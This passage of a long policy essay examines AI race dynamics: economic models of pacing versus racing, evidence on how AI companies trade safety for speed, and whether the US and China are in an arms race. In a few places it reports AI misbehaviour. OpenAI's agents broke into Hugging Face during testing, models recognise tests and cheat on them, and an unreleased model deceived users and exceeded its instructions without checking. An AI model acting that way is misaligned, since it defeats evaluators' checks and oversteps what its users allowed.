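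Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety can keep up. To see when firms would choose it, suppose that a firm's own racing raises its profits by 8 per cent a year and its rival's racing lowers them by 4 per cent a year. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises at half of racing speed, and that the hazard rate is the same however far capabilities exceed it. If both firms slow to match the threshold, each gives up 2 percentage points of profit growth a year, while a firm that slows alone gives up 4 points.

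If the hazard rate is below 2 per cent a year, the firms value the growth from racing more than the added safety from pacing, so they can't sustain pacing. Between 2 and 4 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 4 per cent, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

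Even the low range, where firms still race, includes hazard rates just below 2 per cent a year, which add up to about an 18 per cent chance of disaster over a decade. The cutoffs rise with the rewards of progress, and would be 20 and 40 per cent a year in an industry where capability affected profits ten times as strongly. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

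In the middle range, a firm can't get its rival to slow down just by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The leader would be better off slowing down if its rival responded by slowing down too.

A high hazard rate may also come too late to slow firms down. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, firms keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because a pause would mean a long wait with little growth and continued danger. Restraint works best when firms begin before their capabilities get far ahead of safety. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms then have to slow down less.

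The firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a firm can race while appearing to pace. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if firms would discover a rival's racing soon enough. With the numbers above and profits discounted at 10 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay in discovery of about eight years when the hazard rate is 3 per cent a year, but only about 16 months when it is 2.2 per cent.

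When capabilities are hidden in this way, it is an equilibrium for two firms that start level to both race, whatever the hazard rate. If one slows down and the other doesn't, the one still racing determines the danger, so slowing down makes nobody safer and the cancellation effect returns. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress could make pacing easier to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), their earlier paper, assumes that a firm that stops can't restart. In that model, when the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If neither can reliably see whether the other has stopped, the race becomes a contest over who can hold out longest.

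Tan, Abraham and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh therefore disagree more about what restraint achieves than about the effect of danger. In Tan's model, one side's restraint achieves nothing because the rival deploys anyway. In the RAND model, it helps only if the other country is careful too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger immediately, and its rival can see this and respond. The best model may depend on the rivals. Companies that let outsiders inspect their work are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, while secret military programmes are closer to the rivals in Tan's model.

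### How much slower would a common rule be?

The economist Li Gan quantified the difference between racing and coordination in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power between research on capabilities, research on safety, and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain.

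The main inputs describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates of real companies or risks. Gan took several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies racing at full speed finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan then calculated what would happen if a rule set every company's research share at the single level that maximised their joint payoff.

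| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

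Slowing down helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up every month and makes all later systems less dangerous. But it also means more months of exposure to risky systems, so the benefit depends on how fast people learn about safety. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down.

The companies race because they compete for commercial leadership and because each counts only a third of the danger it creates, since the rest falls on its two rivals (the hazard externality). How much each force matters depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, so removing the contest afterwards contributes only 39 per cent of the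 reduction. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 per cent.

The order in which Gan removes the forces matters because their effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a reduction in danger to justify giving up any benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning. The contest's share of the reduction also depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the reduction when Gan removes it first and 20 per cent when it is second, an average of 44 per cent.

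Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, rather than measuring how strongly real companies respond to it. Only a powerful contest makes companies race that fast when they know they face a 75 per cent risk. A much weaker one would be enough if they thought the danger was smaller. In some cases no contest strength produces that split, for example if full-speed racing takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12 per cent. The results are therefore better evidence that the two forces can reinforce each other than for any particular percentage.

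One company's restraint lowers the risk somewhat in this model, because each company creates part of the danger. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. A voluntary promise to keep to that pace wouldn't last, because each company would gain by breaking it.

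Gan also finds that open source could slow the race if every company published all its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, because that research would advance everyone's systems. Companies would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In reality, companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. The model covers only the danger of misaligned AI, so it leaves out harm from people who misuse what the companies publish.

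### When safety improvements backfire

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord wouldn't slow the race, but it could make each company safer. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the lower danger by spending more on capability research. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. If safety research became more productive instead, faster racing would cancel out between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

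This offset can be larger than the effect it offsets. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a risky technology now, deploy a weaker version that they know how to use more safely, or wait until they understand the technology better. A state that waits and learns enough can eventually use the technology without risk, but its rival may win in the meantime.

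In one example, the states are only moderately hostile, and losing is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. Both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if doing so carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster per attempt. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20 per cent both can. Cutting the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting. More hostile rivals hold back only at higher levels of danger. These thresholds describe the safest equilibrium, so states that expect the worst of each other might deploy even when the danger exceeds them.

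According to Stafford and colleagues, any safety improvement reduces the risk if states are already deploying their most powerful technology. But it can cause harm if only the danger is keeping them from deploying it. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers had avoided fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments to use such weapons while serious risks remain.

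## Competition between AI companies: what the record shows

The race models assume that companies can gain speed by giving up safety. It is hard to find out whether real AI companies do this, because they make such decisions in private and have little reason to admit dropping a precaution to keep up with a competitor. The evidence consists of leaks, published safety policies, statements by staff and a few decisions big enough to make the news. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

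### Time for safety testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but had days for the newer, more powerful o3. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious.

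OpenAI didn't present the change as a response to rivals. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for assessing severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases. Shorter tests might be enough if each model is a small step beyond the last and software does more of the checking. But the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* said that testing had also become less thorough. They were anonymous, and it's unclear whether they knew why managers cut the time or were guessing.

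The complaints continued in 2026, when some outside testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to test models (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They also had problems unrelated to competition: larger tests need more computing power, testers often share one connection with a usage cap, and models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, said testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A company without rivals could treat testers the same way. These reports are therefore better evidence that companies save time on safety than that competition makes them do it.

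After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems and began monitoring its most capable models much more closely. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This supports premise 2, that companies can gain speed by giving up safety, more directly than the leaks do. It also shows a company accepting expense and delay for safety in the middle of a race, though only after the break-in.

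The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This dispute makes the report weak evidence.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if such capabilities appear before the right protections are ready. A company that keeps this commitment while its rivals continue could fall behind, and the leading developers have written their policies to account for that risk.

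A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but not that it has lowered its safeguards.

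The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and loss of control, but the reasoning behind it works better for misuse. A terrorist who can get help from a rival's unprotected model doesn't need OpenAI's, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent little. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape control. Suppose that the rival's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that OpenAI's safeguards keep the separate risk from its own model at 1 per cent. If OpenAI lets its risk rise to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 11 to about 14.5 per cent. That increase is almost as large as the 4 percentage points it would be if the rival didn't exist.

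The requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits the damage. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule couldn't undercut each other's safeguards like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because neither may be less protective than the other. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to loosen their safeguards as it loosened its own. The law might prevent this, since it binds competitors too. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements such as those of the European Union's AI Act, and the clause presumably can't relax those requirements.

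Companies also loosen their policies for reasons with no visible connection to rivals. In the 2025 revision of its safety framework, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company said it did this because persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

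Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked area, until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, however, it found that its upcoming Astra model might already be there in cybersecurity, and said that the framework no longer fitted its systems, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also described stronger safeguards, and released GPT-6 Astra the same month. A halt that lasts until the company has written its own standard can be very short. Competition is an obvious motive for keeping it short, but its role in this case is only an inference.

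Anthropic openly attributed a change in its safety framework to its rivals. The framework, published in 2023, was the first of its kind, and its best-known promise was to pause dangerous AI development. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version that dropped the promise (Anthropic, 2026). The company wrote in the new version that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remained in the July version (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

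The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Similarly, the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said the company's adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

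Anthropic's argument is sound if rivals would continue regardless of a pause, as in Tan's model. But if a pause would lead them to slow down too, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's, withdrawing a public promise to pause does harm. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judged that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

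### What the companies' own researchers say

The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he sees as a race with OpenAI to build systems that may be impossible to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best.

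Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd, given the stakes, and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki was warning about the future, while Coxon accused the companies of already behaving irresponsibly.

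More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Statements like these are good evidence that people in the industry believe falling behind would hurt their companies. For premise 1, that rivals gain from being first, this belief matters as much as whether it is true, because companies will race for an advantage even if they only think it exists.

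The statements are weaker evidence that competition has made any particular product less safe. Coxon gave up a job over his view, which is a reason to take it seriously, but neither he nor Pachocki named a test or safeguard that a company had dropped because of a rival. A company that doesn't want to stop would also find it convenient to say "We can't stop alone." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the petition's wording.

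One way to test such claims is to see how companies respond to rules that would also bind their competitors. A company held back only by its rivals should welcome such rules. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company might have good objections to a particular bill, and state laws can't resolve international competition. Still, if Bores is right about the lobbying, fear of rivals at best partly explains OpenAI's behavior.

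### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and did more than people had asked it to do, without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

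OpenAI publicly gave up a finished flagship model because of how it behaved in tests. This is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that competition always overrides caution. But an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Customers who gave it access to their email or accounts would soon have complained, so commercial interest and safety both favoured cancelling it. A harder test of a company's caution would be a model that customers love but that is dangerous in ways they can't see.

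Cancelling it may also have done OpenAI little harm. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, followed by two other models, Sol and Luna, so it still had new products to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026) that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know what schedule the company would otherwise have kept. Three launches in one month suggest that OpenAI releases models quickly even when slowed.

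### Can companies compete on safety instead?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can also make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic set out to show that it could build carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". For this to work, a careful company has to gain something from its care, such as customers who want reliable products or researchers who would rather work there. Rivals then have to copy its practices or lose out.

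AI companies have clearly copied some of each other's safety practices. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on Meta's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The timing fits Amodei's argument, although the Hugging Face incident had already given OpenAI a strong reason of its own to give outsiders access.

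The practices that have spread most easily are those that barely slow companies down. A company can write a risk report or host an evaluator in its offices without delaying its next model by much. A promise to pause could delay the model by months, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so. Companies have sometimes slowed down, but only briefly so far. OpenAI slowed its training in August, and Anthropic announced in November that it would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks.

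Customers can reward only the safety they can see. They notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, but they can't tell whether its developer has reduced a small chance of catastrophe, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt aren't customers. Giving outside evaluators better access would help customers see the risk, but it wouldn't give the other people at risk any influence over developers. Amodei doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough either. In the same essay, he warns that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom and argues that limiting the pace of progress requires coordination across the industry.

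### Competing without releasing anything

A model can help a company compete even if the company decides not to sell it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. These models write code, run experiments and help build their successors, so a company that shelves a model may still use it to develop the next one sooner.

AI companies already use their own models extensively. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' report on the petition. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

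In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

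Anthropic is right about loss of control. Keeping a model internal stops criminals from misusing it, but the model may have wider permissions inside the company than any customer would give it, including access to the code and computing power used to build the next model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quoted that July, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Internal use is also hard for rivals to observe, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep both companies racing.

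OpenAI's policies cover some of this. Its 2025 framework applies to important agents used only internally, and requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of models with strong hacking abilities. It also sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research too much, which is reached if the company can, for several months, produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI expects that its current oversight might not maintain human control at that speed, and it would have to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, the company argued for a check much earlier than one before release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training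 run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

Heavy internal use fits premise 3, that competition widens the scope of AI, but doesn't prove it. A company with no rivals would also want AI to help with its research, but competition adds a reason to keep using a model that isn't safe enough to sell. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe whether a model is used internally or released. If the company applies the same standard to both, cancelling a release should also restrict what the model does internally.

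### How experts rank the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answered anonymously in three rounds from September to November 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

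Experts rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If organisations and governments added no new precautions, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a margin of error from about 12 to 22 per cent. The order within the top five means little, because the average scores differ by only 0.05.

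The study's description of the risk makes the result less useful as evidence about companies. The experts read that developers or states compete by rapidly building and deploying AI, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Since the description already included the claim that competition makes AI less safe, their answers aren't evidence that it does. The description also combined companies with states. Experts rated only the fields they had chosen as their own, so those who rated competition may have been the ones already worried about it, a bias that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. When all the experts could pick their top three concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

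The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition lower, at 7 per cent, if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This was one of the largest falls for any risk in the study. The experts may have thought that competition is easier to manage than other dangers, or the estimate may have fallen further because it started higher. Saeri and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

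## Competition between states: whether the United States and China are in an arms race

A government can make all its AI companies follow the same safety rules, so that none loses out to a less careful domestic rival. No authority can do the same for the United States and China. If the two countries are racing, each government has a reason to let its companies cut back on safety. If they aren't, either government would give up much less by slowing its companies down. Experts disagree about whether the countries are racing, partly because they define a race differently.

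### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in a contest that neither wants. In a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The others respond with precautions of their own, which look like new threats. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives an example from the First World War. Germany became interested in poison gas partly because it feared French work on it, and the resulting weapon increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

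Suppose the United States builds a large data centre because it fears falling behind in AI. Chinese planners can't tell whether the models trained there will be used to design medicines or to break into Chinese military networks, and the same model might be used for both. They assume the models will be used for attacks, so they build a data centre too. American planners then take the Chinese data centre as proof that their fear was justified.

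This dilemma may be harder to escape with AI than with ships or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't easily count AI systems and that tests of their abilities are imprecise, so two countries may disagree about who is ahead. Governments may also fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead becomes decisive before anyone can respond.

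### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most widely read arguments for racing in his essay "Situational Awareness" (2024). He feared that superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also argued that racing could make AI safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country far ahead of its rivals could slow down at the critical moment and use part of its lead to work on alignment. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

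According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund shortly after publishing the essay. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He therefore stands to profit from the build-out he recommends, though he may simply be investing in line with his beliefs.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the idea that a healthy lead reduces risk. At an enmity of 1, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent. But the lead in that model comes from skill, and the leader uses all of it to take precautions. A lead gained by skipping precautions improves safety only if the leader takes them later.

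America's lead is also divided among several companies. If the best American company is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of its nearest American rival, it can slow down for about a month before that rival overtakes it. To use the rest of the year for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together, which would probably take a law or an agreement among them. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a poor reason to oppose domestic regulation.

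In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). That week he also said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

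Yet in a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Bessent described China as "trailing substantially". If he was right, the United States could pause for a while and still be ahead when it restarted, so his argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. To rule out both, he would need to show that the lead is too small to be useful for safety work, or that a pause would be hard to end.

### What racing puts at risk

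Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes the United States to three dangers. It could lose the race, since at most one side can win. It could provoke a war, because states have sometimes attacked a rival they expected to become too powerful. And it could lose control of AI, because a race leaves less time for alignment, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

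They are cautious about the second danger. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that seems harmless. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but less likely to guard against losing control. The risk of war would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A race could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

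Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either persuade China to accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

The administration's record on this last point is mixed. According to the Center for American Progress, it set up a secret licensing system for frontier models in 2026. It also used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. These measures restricted only releases, so companies could still develop more powerful models internally. But they show that the administration, which says it can't pause, is willing to hold back its own country's companies when it sees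 a danger.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that military competition in AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more comparable, closely linked rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year and can grow by 20 to 25 per cent. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a classic example.

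Scharre cites one estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request, a different measure, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. But Wallace's test applies to military spending as a whole, and the extra $1 billion is only about 0.14 per cent of a $700 billion budget, so the later figures don't change the result.

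The test also excludes most investment in AI, because most of it comes from private companies and few of their products are weapons. That is a good reason not to call the competition an arms race, but the competition can still be dangerous, since a commercial model can escape control as easily as a military one. The risk of losing control depends on whether the two countries sacrifice safety for speed, not on how much they spend on weapons.

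Scharre himself warns that military competition can erode safety even without an arms race. Besides speeding up combat, it may lead armed forces to deploy AI systems before testing them properly. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

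The Osprey shows that a military can skip safety tests to save time, even though armed forces want equipment they can trust. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is only indirect evidence about competition between states.

### What China appears to want

Much of the evidence suggests that China's government isn't trying to build superintelligence first. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. In a July 2026 speech, Xi placed AI in a line of technologies that began with the steam engine and electricity, and called for it to remain "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese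 President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

China's actions are better evidence than its plans and speeches of whether it is racing to build AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the government is asking what AI can do for its goals over the next five years. It hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one place, which it would probably have to do for a large state AGI project. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

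Other evidence suggests that China does see AI as a contest. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and calling AI a "strategic technology" in 2025. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. JPMorganChase describes AI as "fundamentally a two-country race", citing Chinese strengths such as the country's engineers, cheap models and energy supply. These strengths make China a serious competitor, but they are not evidence of what it is competing for.

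Chinese diplomats publicly oppose rivalry over AI. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). But when American executives called for a slowdown in September, the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun did not endorse one and instead criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Such statements are weak evidence of China's plans, because a country that was racing would also have good reason to make them.

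On balance, the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' judgment that China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence. But this restraint may come partly from a lack of resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China might start racing once it has the resources. Chinese decision-making is also opaque, as Abiri acknowledges, so outsiders have to infer the government's intentions from what it publishes and does.

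China may be racing towards a different goal from the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts America's bet on AGI with China's plan for rapid adoption across industry. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and combining AI with physical machines. Competition over adoption can lead to wider deployment even if nobody builds superintelligence. A country that puts AI into every factory and hospital could gradually lose control of systems it depends on.

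### How companies use the race against regulation

Research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, summarised in Transformer, found that American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China to argue for government contracts and against regulation. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman sought billions in government money for OpenAI, telling American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

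The companies disagree about which policies the race requires. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each has concluded that beating China requires the policy that suits its own business, which is a reason to be suspicious of both. But a claim can be true even if a company gains from it, so the argument that China is not racing to AGI has to rest on evidence about China.

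Abiri asks whether deregulation would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, but it never became law. Its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. Abiri sees a similar dynamic in Beijing, which in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services but kept security assessments and strict rules on content.

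According to Abiri, deregulating for the sake of national security makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- **The lead lasts.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- **Regulation slows companies down a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help innovation.
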